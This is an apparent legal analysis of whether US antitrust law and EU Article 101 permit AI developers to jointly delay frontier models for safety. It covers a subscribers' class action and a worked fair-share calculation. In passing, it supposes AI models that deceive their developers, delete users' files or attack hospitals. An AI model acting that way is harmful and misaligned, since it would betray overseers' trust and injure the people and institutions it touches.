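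### Whether benefits outside the market count

In the example, a delay becomes clearly worthwhile only when a court counts people other than subscribers. The Supreme Court considered a similar question in United States v. Philadelphia National Bank (1963). Two large Philadelphia banks wanted to merge, arguing that a bigger bank could compete with New York banks for large loans and would help Philadelphia's economy. The Court held that more competition in one market couldn't justify less in another. It feared that otherwise every company in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader.

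That was a merger case under a different statute, but the Court reasoned similarly under section 1 in United States v. Topco (1972). About 25 regional supermarket chains sold groceries under a shared brand and gave each other exclusive territories for it. They argued that the brand helped them compete with the national chains. The Court found the arrangement per se illegal and added that only Congress could sacrifice competition in one part of the economy for greater competition in another. Courts have since become more lenient toward joint ventures of this kind, though plaintiffs still rely on that passage.

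United States v. Brown University (1993) is more encouraging for developers. MIT and the eight Ivy League universities had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to offer roughly the same amount to a student admitted by several of them. Some students paid more as a result. MIT argued that the agreement freed money for poorer applicants and made the student body more diverse, which improved education for everyone. A trial judge found the agreement unlawful after a shortened inquiry, but the Third Circuit appeals court ordered a full inquiry that took these benefits seriously. The case then settled. People who argue for counting social benefits often cite it, but the intended beneficiaries were students, who are the universities' customers.

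In Ohio v. American Express (2018), the Supreme Court counted benefits to a second group by defining the market to include it. American Express stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards. The shops paid higher fees, but cardholders got better rewards. The Court put shops and cardholders in a single market because every card payment is a sale to both, and the plaintiffs lost because they had shown harm only to the shops. AI developers can't easily use this reasoning, because a Claude subscription is a sale to the subscriber and not to others who benefit from its safety, such as a hospital that a safer Claude won't attack.

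The Supreme Court could have decided in NCAA v. Alston whether a benefit in one market can justify harm to competition in another. The NCAA defended its limits on what colleges could offer athletes by arguing that they benefited fans, who are in a different market. Outside groups asked the Court not to let benefits to fans justify harm to athletes, but the athletes hadn't raised the point, so the Court didn't decide it.

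The appeals courts have since treated this issue differently. In Deslandes v. McDonald's (2023), about a rule that stopped restaurants from hiring each other's workers, the Seventh Circuit said that benefits to customers couldn't justify harm to workers. In the Epic case, the Ninth Circuit said that the Supreme Court's precedents were unclear and didn't decide the issue.

Under settled law, benefits in one market can't justify a merger that harms competition in another, and defendants can't argue that competition itself is bad. Courts haven't settled whether a section 1 defendant may justify harm in one market by showing more competition in another. Even if that defence is allowed, it might not help AI developers much. The people outside the harmed market in these cases were nearly all buyers of something, such as loans or football tickets. Protecting a person who buys nothing doesn't increase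 competition in any market, so developers would have to persuade a court to accept both a benefit outside the harmed market and a kind of benefit that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to consider.

### Whether Project Glasswing is a restraint

The ProMarket analysis raises a different problem, which is that Project Glasswing gave a selected group a powerful tool that their competitors couldn't buy. The strongest argument that this is legal is that a company may normally choose its own customers. If Anthropic alone decided who got Mythos Preview, the per se rule against agreements between competitors would not apply.

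The members' own promises are easier to challenge. In Associated Press v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that a news agency had broken the law by letting member newspapers make it hard for their local competitors to join and by forbidding members to pass its news to outsiders. Glasswing's early confidentiality terms also kept information from non-members, and some members sell security products that compete with those of companies left out. But there is no sign that members could veto a competitor's admission, and Anthropic soon relaxed the terms and enlarged the group.

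A court would therefore probably apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court said in Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985) that shutting a competitor out of a joint venture isn't per se illegal unless the venture has market power or controls something its competitors need. A plaintiff would have to show that a security company couldn't compete without Mythos, which became harder to argue as other developers released similar models. The defence would again face the problem of outside benefits, because Project Glasswing's best justification is that it protects everybody who uses the repaired software, and most of those users are outside the market for security tools.

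### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, is a proposed class action in which the four want to represent all paying US subscribers to these services. They make one claim, under section 1, and ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

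The plaintiffs say that the companies made the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the rivals' replies on the same day as the acceptance. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. Stan reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

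The harm they claim is unusual, because nobody's subscription went up in price. A subscriber pays for the best current models and for a stream of improvements, they argue, so the same monthly fee buys less if the improvements come more slowly. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". In the earlier example it would be $6 per subscriber for a three-month delay. Triple damages for 100 million subscribers would then come to

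100 million × $6 × 3 = $1.8 billion,

and a court could make any one of the developers pay the whole amount.

The plaintiffs may have trouble proving a loss because, as Levine notes, they admit that the alleged slowdown hasn't yet affected the products. They also have to show an agreement, and "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to any particular action or date. Altman committed only to the first step of Amodei's plan, outside evaluators, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. The July statement is weak evidence too, because it was a request for government action, and antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together. The alleged working group could matter more if its records show that the companies discussed dates or limits on training.

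The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't mind the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. But they argue, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to the reasoning in Professional Engineers. Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't claim the danger is fake, and they wouldn't need to, since the Court in that case never asked whether the danger was real.

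If there were a real delay, the plaintiffs would bear the burden of it, while most of the benefit, as in the earlier example, would go to people who don't subscribe. Those people have no part in the case, and they couldn't bring a similar one to demand more caution, because antitrust law is for people harmed by a loss of competition.

In November a group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Meta in San Francisco. They want a court to stop the development of the most advanced models, and they rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Other plaintiffs are suing all of these companies except Meta for allegedly agreeing to slow down. If the nonprofits won, developers that obeyed the order would be complying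 with the law, much as they would be under Alaga and Schuett's pausing requirements.

The subscribers' case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November). That keeps the four companies in one case, but it doesn't mean the judge thinks they made an unlawful agreement. Levine gives 23 December as the date of the first case conference.

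### Whether existing law is enough

Current and former officials mostly say that developers don't need special treatment. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, says that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is more suspicious. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, as quoted by Mondaq.

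Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic didn't test each other's unreleased models in 2025.

Kanter and Felstead disagree less than they appear to. Kanter's reassurance covers security work and threat sharing, and he adds that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. Felstead is mainly concerned about a coordinated pause, which Kanter doesn't defend. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause than one would expect from Professional Engineers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But badly built bridges often endangered outsiders too, and the Court didn't make an exception for them. The size of the possible disaster is a better distinction, though no court has yet accepted it.

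For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts in November whether developers who agree to slow down need an exemption or guidance. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but agency guidance would help. One expert preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep people safe. Another warned that some industries have used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors, as the conduit makers did.

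The most searching answer came from an expert who thought that Professional Engineers arguably forbids courts to weigh safety against a loss of competition, and that the antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it. The expert also thought that if the agencies counted safety as a benefit, they might have to count other popular social goals too. This is a serious problem for the delay in the example, because a judge would have to decide whether the repair lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and an antitrust lawyer's training doesn't help with that. The expert still wanted the agencies to issue guidance. They could promise not to sue over certain agreements, but if the precedent does forbid balancing, they couldn't authorise a court to weigh safety against competition.

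### What guidance the agencies offer

The clearest guidance is the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which covers the exchange of technical information about threats. Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A warning about hackers using a model to write malicious code fits both fairly well, but a warning that a model has started to deceive its developers may not, because no one is attacking a computer system.

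For anything else, a developer can describe its plans to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. According to ICLE, the department wrote in 2020 that a scheme for licensing 5G patents together was unlikely to harm competition, partly because each patent owner could still make its own deals. Developers planning joint tests could offer a similar safeguard by leaving every company free to release its model whatever the result.

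The procedure can take months, which is a long time in AI, though the agencies can work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about cooperation against Covid-19 within seven days. A developer also has to reveal its plans to them, and a refusal would leave it worse off than if it had never asked.

Until December 2024 companies could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, published in 2000. These described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not object. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of any affected market, and another covered research if at least three independent competitors were doing similar work outside the collaboration. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated and did not replace them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, and his colleague Melissa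 Holyoak warned that this would leave businesses "grasping in the dark".

In 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. ICLE wants them to restore the safety zone for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and to set a higher limit of 25% for research. Neither change would help frontier developers much, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together almost certainly have more than a quarter of the market for advanced models, and the old safety zones never covered per se illegal agreements. It would be more useful to these developers if the agencies said when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead suggests.

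Agency guidance would protect developers only from the agencies themselves. Mondaq notes that a court may find guidance persuasive but that private plaintiffs can still sue, and Felstead adds that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal policy. The White House's approval wouldn't be a defence either. In a 1940 case about price fixing by oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of the scheme couldn't have given the companies immunity. The six companies that signed the September accord with Trump therefore took on joint commitments at the government's invitation without any protection from lawsuits by their own subscribers.

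## The European requirement of a fair share for consumers

European Union law lets companies try to justify any agreement between competitors, even one to delay new models, whereas an American court that finds an agreement per se illegal won't consider any argument about safety. Companies rarely succeed in justifying the worst kinds of agreement. To be justified, an agreement must meet four conditions in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The hardest for a safety agreement to meet is that consumers must receive a fair share of the benefits.

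### The ban and the four conditions

Paragraph 1 of Article 101 bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The ban covers any form of cooperation between actual or potential competitors, as Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues explain in *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (2023). A restriction "by object", such as price fixing, is so likely to do harm that an authority can condemn it without measuring its effects. For other agreements, the authority has to show actual or likely harm, such as higher prices or slower innovation. Paragraph 2 makes banned agreements void. The European Commission, which enforces the ban with national authorities, can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

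The EU's Court of Justice held in 2008 that an agreement can restrict competition "by object" even if it also has a legitimate aim. The case concerned a plan by Ireland's main beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed in business paying the others to leave. The processors argued that the industry had too many plants to survive. A coordinated delay by AI developers has a very different aim, but it too is a promise by competitors to supply less than they could.

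The European Commission is slightly more lenient toward sustainability agreements, which it discusses in chapter 9 of its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), usually called the Horizontal Guidelines because they cover agreements between competitors. Under paragraph 534, companies can present evidence that sustainability is the agreement's main object. If the evidence casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine its effects before condemning it, unless the companies are using sustainability to disguise a limit on output or innovation.

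Paragraph 3 of Article 101 saves a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. The European Union's *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement* (2023), a note from the Commission to the OECD, lists them:

- The agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.
- The agreement is indispensable for achieving those benefits.
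- It doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

An authority or a plaintiff has to prove that an agreement restricts competition. The companies then have to prove that it meets all four conditions. Until 2004 they could notify the Commission of an agreement and wait for its approval, but now they have to judge for themselves whether it meets the conditions and risk a fine if the Commission disagrees. The burden of proof matters a great deal when the benefit is a small reduction in the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

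### The conditions that a delay might meet

A three-month delay to repair a known flaw has a reasonable chance of meeting three of the four conditions. The European Commission reads the requirement of progress broadly, and paragraphs 557 and 558 include better quality, more innovation and more resilient infrastructure. A repair that makes a cyberattack less likely could count as any of these. But under paragraph 559 the benefit must be objective, concrete and verifiable, and the companies must estimate its size. Developers could show that the flaw is gone by testing the model before and after the repair, but it would be much harder to show that the repair lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point.

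A 2007 decision suggests how the Commission might treat such a figure. The Commission rejected Mastercard's argument that a fee retailers' banks paid to cardholders' banks increased the use of cards. According to the European Union, Mastercard had only abstract economic models to support this, while card use was among the highest in Europe in some countries whose card schemes had operated without the fee for decades. AI developers have no comparable statistics for or against their forecasts, so they would have to rely more on their models of risk than Mastercard did on its economic models.

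On indispensability, the European Commission starts from the position that each company should decide for itself how to be sustainable, because customers will reward good decisions (paragraph 562). It then accepts some exceptions that fit AI quite well, including cases where customers lack the knowledge to judge whether an agreement's benefits outweigh its costs (paragraph 563) and cases where companies would lose out by moving first (paragraph 566). Askell and colleagues gave both problems among their reasons for thinking that competition produces too little AI safety.

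Existing regulation can defeat the argument, because paragraph 564 rules out an agreement to do what the law already obliges each company to do alone. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei was asking for became law in Europe in August 2025. Developers therefore couldn't justify a restrictive agreement as necessary to meet their duties under the AI Act. Paragraph 565 does allow agreements that set standards substantially higher than the law requires, and the Act doesn't require anyone to wait three months. But the developers would still have to explain why each couldn't repair its own model and release it when ready.

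The last condition, that some competition must survive, is easier to meet. Under paragraph 593, an agreement can cover a whole industry if the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important feature, such as price. Paragraph 596 also permits a temporary loss of competition that has no effect afterwards. Developers waiting three months could still compete on the price and quality of the models already on sale. An open-ended pause would be harder to defend, and even a short one might change which company leads when it ends.

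### Which benefits reach consumers

In paragraph 569, the European Commission defines "consumers" as all direct and indirect customers for the products. To give them a "fair share", the agreement must fully compensate them for any harm, leaving them no worse off overall. A large benefit to everyone else can't make up for even a small net loss to customers.

An agreement can meet the fair-share requirement even if some customers lose. In Asnef-Equifax (2006), Spanish lenders wanted to share a register of people's debts, which would have made credit harder to get for some borrowers and easier for others. The Court of Justice held that the test was the overall effect on consumers in the relevant markets. If AI developers agreed to delay a new model, the harm to a software company that badly needed it next month would not make the agreement unlawful, provided that customers as a group gained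 enough.

The Commission recognises three kinds of benefit that can compensate them:

| Kind of benefit | Defined in | Commission's example | Possible example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual use value | Paragraph 571 | Organic vegetables that taste better | A repaired model that doesn't delete its user's files |
| Individual non-use value | Paragraph 575 | A washing liquid that pollutes water less | A subscriber's satisfaction that the model won't harm a stranger |
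| Collective benefit | Paragraph 582 | Cleaner air where drivers live | A lower risk of disaster for all residents |

Individual use value is the ordinary benefit of a better or cheaper product. Individual non-use value comes from customers' concern for other people. Some customers will pay more for furniture made from sustainably grown wood because they want forests to survive, even though the furniture is no more comfortable. The Commission treats non-use value as a kind of quality and lets companies measure it by asking customers what they would pay.

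Paragraph 579 warns, though, that what people say in surveys may differ from what they do in shops, and paragraph 580 tells companies not to project their own preferences onto their customers. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two would be worth the wait shows only his own preference. Developers would need evidence that subscribers share it, and that they would still share it if the question mentioned the cost.

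A collective benefit doesn't depend on what customers think of the product. It goes to a wider section of society, and the European Commission will count the part that reaches customers in the relevant market. Under paragraph 587, the companies have to do four things:

- describe the benefits clearly and provide evidence that they have occurred or are likely to
- define the beneficiaries
- show that customers in the relevant market substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or form part of them
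- show that the customers' share of the collective benefit, together with any individual benefits, outweighs the harm to them

Paragraph 585 illustrates the overlap. People who buy cleaner fuel breathe the same air as everyone else in the area, so the cleaner air can count. But when Europeans buy clothes made from sustainable cotton, the benefits to soil and water stay where the cotton grows, so they can count only if the buyers are willing to pay for them.

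AI safety is more like the fuel example than the cotton one. A disaster that hit the whole internet would hit subscribers too, so they plainly form part of the beneficiaries. It is less clear whether they overlap with them "substantially", because a footnote to the condition says this is less likely when the benefits are dispersed among a large section of society. But the condition's wording makes forming part of the beneficiaries enough, so the serious obstacle is the requirement of compensation.

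### How the rule became stricter

In 1999 the Commission was more willing to count benefits to society. The members of CECED, an association of appliance manufacturers, had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines, which made up 10–11% of sales. Together they had more than 95% of the EU market. The Commission allowed the agreement, in its first decision on a plan by nearly a whole European industry to withdraw products for environmental reasons.

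The Commission's main reason was the conventional one that buyers would pay more for a machine but soon save as much on electricity. It also estimated the damage that lower emissions of carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide would prevent, and concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It added that consumers would receive a fair share "even if no benefits accrued to individual purchasers of machines".

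That sentence would help AI developers a great deal. By the same reasoning, a delay that costs subscribers $600 million and brings residents $1 billion could meet the fair share requirement. But the European Union now treats the sentence as unnecessary to the decision, since the savings on electricity seemed to be enough on their own. In its 2004 guidelines, the Commission said that benefits in one market normally can't make up for harm in another, with an exception when the markets are related and the group of consumers is substantially the same.

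An airline case from 2013 shows how narrow this exception is. Air Canada, United and Lufthansa shared revenue on transatlantic flights, and the Commission feared higher fares for premium passengers between Frankfurt and New York. The airlines pointed to benefits on connecting routes, such as Prague to New York through Frankfurt. The Commission agreed to consider those routes but counted only benefits to passengers who also flew between Frankfurt and New York. The airlines eventually offered take-off and landing slots to competitors.

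The Court of Justice came closest to addressing the question in its 2014 Mastercard judgment, on the fee that the Commission had prohibited. Retailers bore the cost of the fee, and Mastercard argued that it benefited cardholders. The Court was willing to consider both sides of the payment system. But it held that advantages to cardholders couldn't by themselves make up for the harm to retailers without proof of appreciable advantages in the retailers' own market, particularly since the two groups weren't substantially the same. The US Supreme Court avoided this problem in American Express by putting both groups in a single market.

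Developers could try to rely on the Court's proviso, since subscribers in the delay example receive an appreciable benefit of $300 million. Perhaps the judgment then allows developers to add benefits from outside the market. The European Commission reads it differently, citing a passage that requires a beneficial effect on all consumers in the relevant markets, though it concedes that the EU courts have never dealt explicitly with benefits outside the market. The courts seem more likely to follow the Commission's reading. Even on the developers' reading, the delay example differs from the Court's case, because cardholders were customers of the same payment system as the retailers, while a hospital that uses no AI isn't a customer of anyone in the example.

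The Commission used washing machines as an example again in paragraph 603 of the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines. In this invented case, all producers agree to phase out their three least efficient classes of machine, which make up about 35% of sales. People who would have bought those machines pay at least €40–70 more. The average buyer gets the money back in one to two years through lower bills, and everyone benefits from less pollution. Part of that environmental benefit counts towards consumers' fair share because people with washing machines are "the overwhelming majority of the overall population".

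An authority can count an agreement's benefit to all of society or only the part that goes to buyers. This choice can decide a case about AI subscriptions, which many households don't buy, but it hardly matters when nearly every household buys the product.

### The calculation for a three-month delay

The delay in the earlier example fails the fair-share condition, because subscribers lose $600 million and receive only $300 million of the residents' $1 billion benefit. Residents as a whole would still gain $400 million after subtracting the subscribers' loss.

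Let s be the share of residents who are consumers in the relevant market, B the benefit to all residents and H the harm to those consumers. If the benefit falls evenly on residents, the delay passes when

s × B ≥ H.

With the figures in the example, this means

s ≥ $600 million ÷ $1 billion = 60%.

Subscribers would therefore have to be at least 60% of residents, twice their actual share of 30%. This assumes the total harm stays at $600 million, so adding subscribers who also lose by waiting wouldn't help, because they would increase the harm. The delay could meet the requirement if the 100 million subscribers lived in a country of 167 million people that expected the same $1 billion benefit.

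The agreement could also pass if the market included another 100 million people who lose nothing by waiting. Users of a free version might lose nothing if only paying subscribers would have received the new model. Whether these users count as consumers could then decide the case. The European Union describes consumers as "direct and indirect users" of the products, which seems to include them. The description might also cover people whose bank uses one of the models for fraud checks, but they too could lose something if better fraud checks arrived later.

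The test is harder to pass when the benefits come later than the harm, because paragraph 591 of the Horizontal Guidelines requires companies to discount such benefits. Subscribers would lose their $600 million within three months, while residents might benefit from the lower risk for years. If the benefit arrived after two years on average, a discount rate of 5% a year would reduce the residents' $1 billion to $907 million and raise the threshold to 66%.

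Leakage can make the threshold impossible to reach. If an outsider released a comparable model after one month, the residents' remaining $333 million wouldn't cover a loss of $600 million even if every resident were a subscriber. The European Commission similarly says in paragraph 586 that if only two of ten washing machine producers gave up their dirtier models, buyers could switch to the other eight and pollution would hardly fall. It adds that an agreement with so few members would do less harm to competition.

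The developers could instead shorten the delay. If six weeks were enough for the repair, subscribers would lose $300 million and gain $300 million, and an overall effect of zero just meets the requirement. This gives developers a reason to work out how long a repair takes rather than agree on a round number of months.

The delay may have a better chance of passing if non-use value is counted. Subscribers fall short by $3 each, or $1 a month, so the delay would pass if they valued the protection of other people at that amount on average. If they cared only about their fellow residents, who gain $700 million, they would have to value each dollar of that gain at about 43 cents. If they cared equally about people abroad, 8 cents would be enough. The survey would need to separate this concern from what subscribers would pay for their own safety, because the calculation already includes their own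 $300 million benefit.

Some subscribers would clearly object, as the four who sued in California did. That alone wouldn't make an agreement fail the requirement, since only the overall effect matters under paragraph 581. The developers might not need exact figures for the collective benefit either. Under paragraph 588, reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations carry particular weight, so a national AI institute's tests might help. Where nobody can quantify a benefit, paragraph 589 allows other evidence of a clear and more than marginal effect on consumers, though the Commission admits there that it has little experience of measuring collective benefits. But a general description of the danger wouldn't be enough against a plaintiff who could show a loss of $6 per subscriber.

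### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

The European Commission defines sustainable development in paragraph 517 as society's ability to use today's resources without compromising future generations' ability to meet their own needs. The definition covers economic, environmental and social development. The Commission's open-ended list of aims includes addressing climate change, upholding human rights, ensuring animal welfare and fostering "resilient infrastructure and innovation".

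Preventing an AI attack on hospitals or power stations fits fairly easily under "resilient infrastructure". If AI could cause a catastrophe that lasted for generations, preventing it would also fit the concern for future people. But the Commission says it wrote the chapter because of its commitment to the European Green Deal, and the list includes innovation, which a coordinated delay slows, but not AI safety. A developer could rely on the chapter more safely for a measure that protects infrastructure than for a general plan to slow development.

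Whether a safety agreement is classified as a sustainability agreement matters less for the fair-share condition than for the special treatment that the Commission gives to sustainability standards. The European Union finds no legal ground for giving environmental aims priority over other aims in the treaties, such as employment, consumer protection and animal welfare. So if cleaner air counts as a collective benefit, it would be odd to exclude a lower risk of cyberattack merely because it isn't called a sustainability benefit.

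Paragraph 549 sets out this protected route, which lawyers call the "soft safe harbour". A common standard is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

- The process for writing it is transparent and open to all interested competitors.
- Companies that don't want to take part have no obligation to follow it.
- Participants remain free to apply higher standards.
- They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard needs.
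- Companies that didn't help to write it can adopt it later on equal terms.
- Either it causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

A common method for sealing test environments could meet all six conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed the 20% limit, but customers would hardly notice how the companies secured their tests. Such a method might not need the protected route, since paragraph 529 generally leaves internal corporate conduct outside Article 101. However, the Commission's examples are modest, such as printing fewer documents, and a security rule that slowed research would go further than these.

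A capability threshold that keeps models off the market is less likely to qualify, because customers would get a less capable product for a time, which may be a significant fall in quality. Little, Berg and colleagues complain in *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* that the Commission doesn't explain what makes a price increase "significant". The same uncertainty applies to quality. A coordinated delay probably can't use the protected route at all, because paragraph 538 excludes agreements that limit the participants' output.

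Under paragraph 552, an agreement that misses the protected route needs a full examination but isn't automatically unlawful. Paragraph 548 is more awkward for AI. There the European Commission treats an agreement to put direct pressure on outsiders not to sell products below the standard as a restriction by object. Participants worried about leakage therefore couldn't agree to press Meta into holding back a model, and could only make the standard attractive enough for Meta to join.

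Governments could change the legal position themselves. Under paragraph 528, the ban doesn't cover agreements that solely ensure compliance with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding international treaty. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. If that call led to a treaty with precise rules on testing, and some governments failed to enforce them, developers could agree among themselves to follow the rules. Paragraph 598 also protects companies that a public authority has compelled to make an agreement. Encouragement isn't enough under paragraph 597, so a European version of the accord with Trump would give its signatories little protection.

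### Public aims that fall outside the ban

Another defence doesn't require developers to compensate subscribers. The Court of Justice has sometimes held that a restriction serving a legitimate public aim doesn't breach paragraph 1, so the companies don't have to meet the four conditions. The restriction has to be inherent in pursuing the aim and go no further than necessary.

This defence began with Wouters (2002), a case about a Dutch Bar rule that forbade lawyers to go into partnership with accountants. The Court accepted that the rule limited competition, since joint firms could have offered clients a wider service. It still upheld the rule, because the Bar could reasonably think it necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect clients' secrets. In Meca-Medina (2006), two long-distance swimmers suspended for doping challenged the anti-doping rules. The Court applied the same reasoning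 and rejected their challenge.

Safety has not been a reliable argument under this test. Italy had let a body made up mostly of road transport industry representatives set minimum operating costs, below which hauliers' prices couldn't fall. The stated purpose was road safety. The Court held in 2014 that a general reference to safety didn't justify the scheme, and that limits on speed and driving hours protected road users more directly. The argument was close to the one the American engineers made in 1978, but it failed for a narrower reason. The Court left room for safety as a justification if there was a demonstrated link between the restriction and safer roads. AI developers with a known flaw and a tested repair might be able to show a similar link.

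In its Superleague judgment of December 2023, the Court held that the Wouters defence doesn't cover restrictions by object, the most serious kind, however legitimate their aim. Companies can justify such restrictions only by proving that they meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). The case concerned the football associations FIFA and UEFA, which required new competitions to get their approval and threatened clubs and players who joined an unapproved one. The Court also faulted the associations for lacking transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria for approval.

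The outcome depends largely on how a court classifies a coordinated delay. If it is a restriction by object, the developers have to show that subscribers receive a fair share of the benefits, and in the example they can't. If it restricts competition only by effect, they can argue that it is justified because it protects the public, including the 233 million residents who don't subscribe.

The European Commission wouldn't welcome that argument. It acknowledges the Wouters cases in a footnote to paragraph 521 of its Guidelines, but insists in the text that companies can't escape the ban simply by referring to a sustainability objective. Little and colleagues take this to mean that the Commission won't apply those cases generally to sustainability agreements. They note that the cases arose in special circumstances, where lawyers and sports bodies were regulating their own activities. The Guidelines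 don't bind the Court of Justice, so developers could still try the argument there. Four companies that privately agree on a pause don't much resemble a Bar or a sports federation. An independent testing body with published criteria, open to every developer, would have a stronger case.

### What the Commission has said about slowing down

The Commission's public reaction to Amodei's essay was mostly about regulation. Two days after the essay appeared, the spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission favoured innovation that complied fully with the AI Act. Companies had to prove that their services were safe for Europeans, and he left it to them to decide whether to stop developing unsafe models, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. He didn't mention competition law in the reported exchange.

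Regnier knew of no contact from Anthropic about its proposal. According to Politis, he added that the Commission wouldn't enter into such bilateral discussions anyway, but in Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* he only declined to comment on any bilateral discussions. The difference matters a little because a developer that wanted reassurance about a safety agreement would have to approach the Commission somehow.

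The European Commission gives informal guidance on individual agreements that raise new or unresolved questions, and chapter 9 of its Horizontal Guidelines specifically offers this for sustainability agreements. In July 2025 it issued a guidance letter to port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together. A coordinated delay in AI would raise new questions too, but the developers would have to describe their plans to the authority that could fine them.

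Teresa Ribera, the European commissioner in charge of competition, spoke about AI in New York on 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay. Perlman (2026) reports her remarks under the headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If competition does reduce risk, an agreement to compete less is harder to justify. Perlman reports that Ribera also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In an extract from the speech published by the European Commission, she said that a key focus of enforcement was stopping large technology companies from extending their past dominance into AI. At the same event, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

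Ribera had told a conference in Berlin in March that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". The Commission similarly objects to counting benefits outside the market because, it argues, competition authorities lack both the expertise and the democratic mandate to balance them for society as a whole. The Dutch, Austrian and British authorities have been more willing to count such benefits for some environmental agreements.

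## Arguments over counting benefits to people outside the market

The three-month delay fails the European test because the Commission would count only $300 million of the $1 billion it brings to residents. Some lawyers, economists and competition authorities think that benefits to everyone should count, at least for some agreements. Their argument has four premises:

1. People who buy a product help to cause harm to others.
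2. An agreement between the sellers would reduce that harm.
3. Those others matter as much as the buyers.
4. An authority can estimate the reduction well enough to compare it with what the buyers lose.

If all four premises are true, it seems wrong to block an agreement that does more good than harm just because most of the good goes to people who aren't buyers. The debate has mostly been about climate change, which fits them well. AI fits less well, because subscribers contribute less directly to the danger and nobody can measure it accurately.

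### Whether subscribers help to cause the danger

An obvious objection to the wider test is that buyers would subsidise people outside the market. In the delay example, subscribers give up $600 million, while other residents give up nothing and gain $700 million. Rosenboom, Moore and colleagues suggest in *Sustainable Divergence between the UK and the EU* that this objection may have influenced the European Commission.

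Supporters of the wider test answer that people outside the market already subsidise buyers. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and if the price doesn't cover all the damage, other people bear the rest. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, where Dolmans practises, made this "polluter pays" argument to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It wanted the CMA to allow necessary agreements that raise prices by less than the social cost they avoid, even if buyers are not fully compensated.

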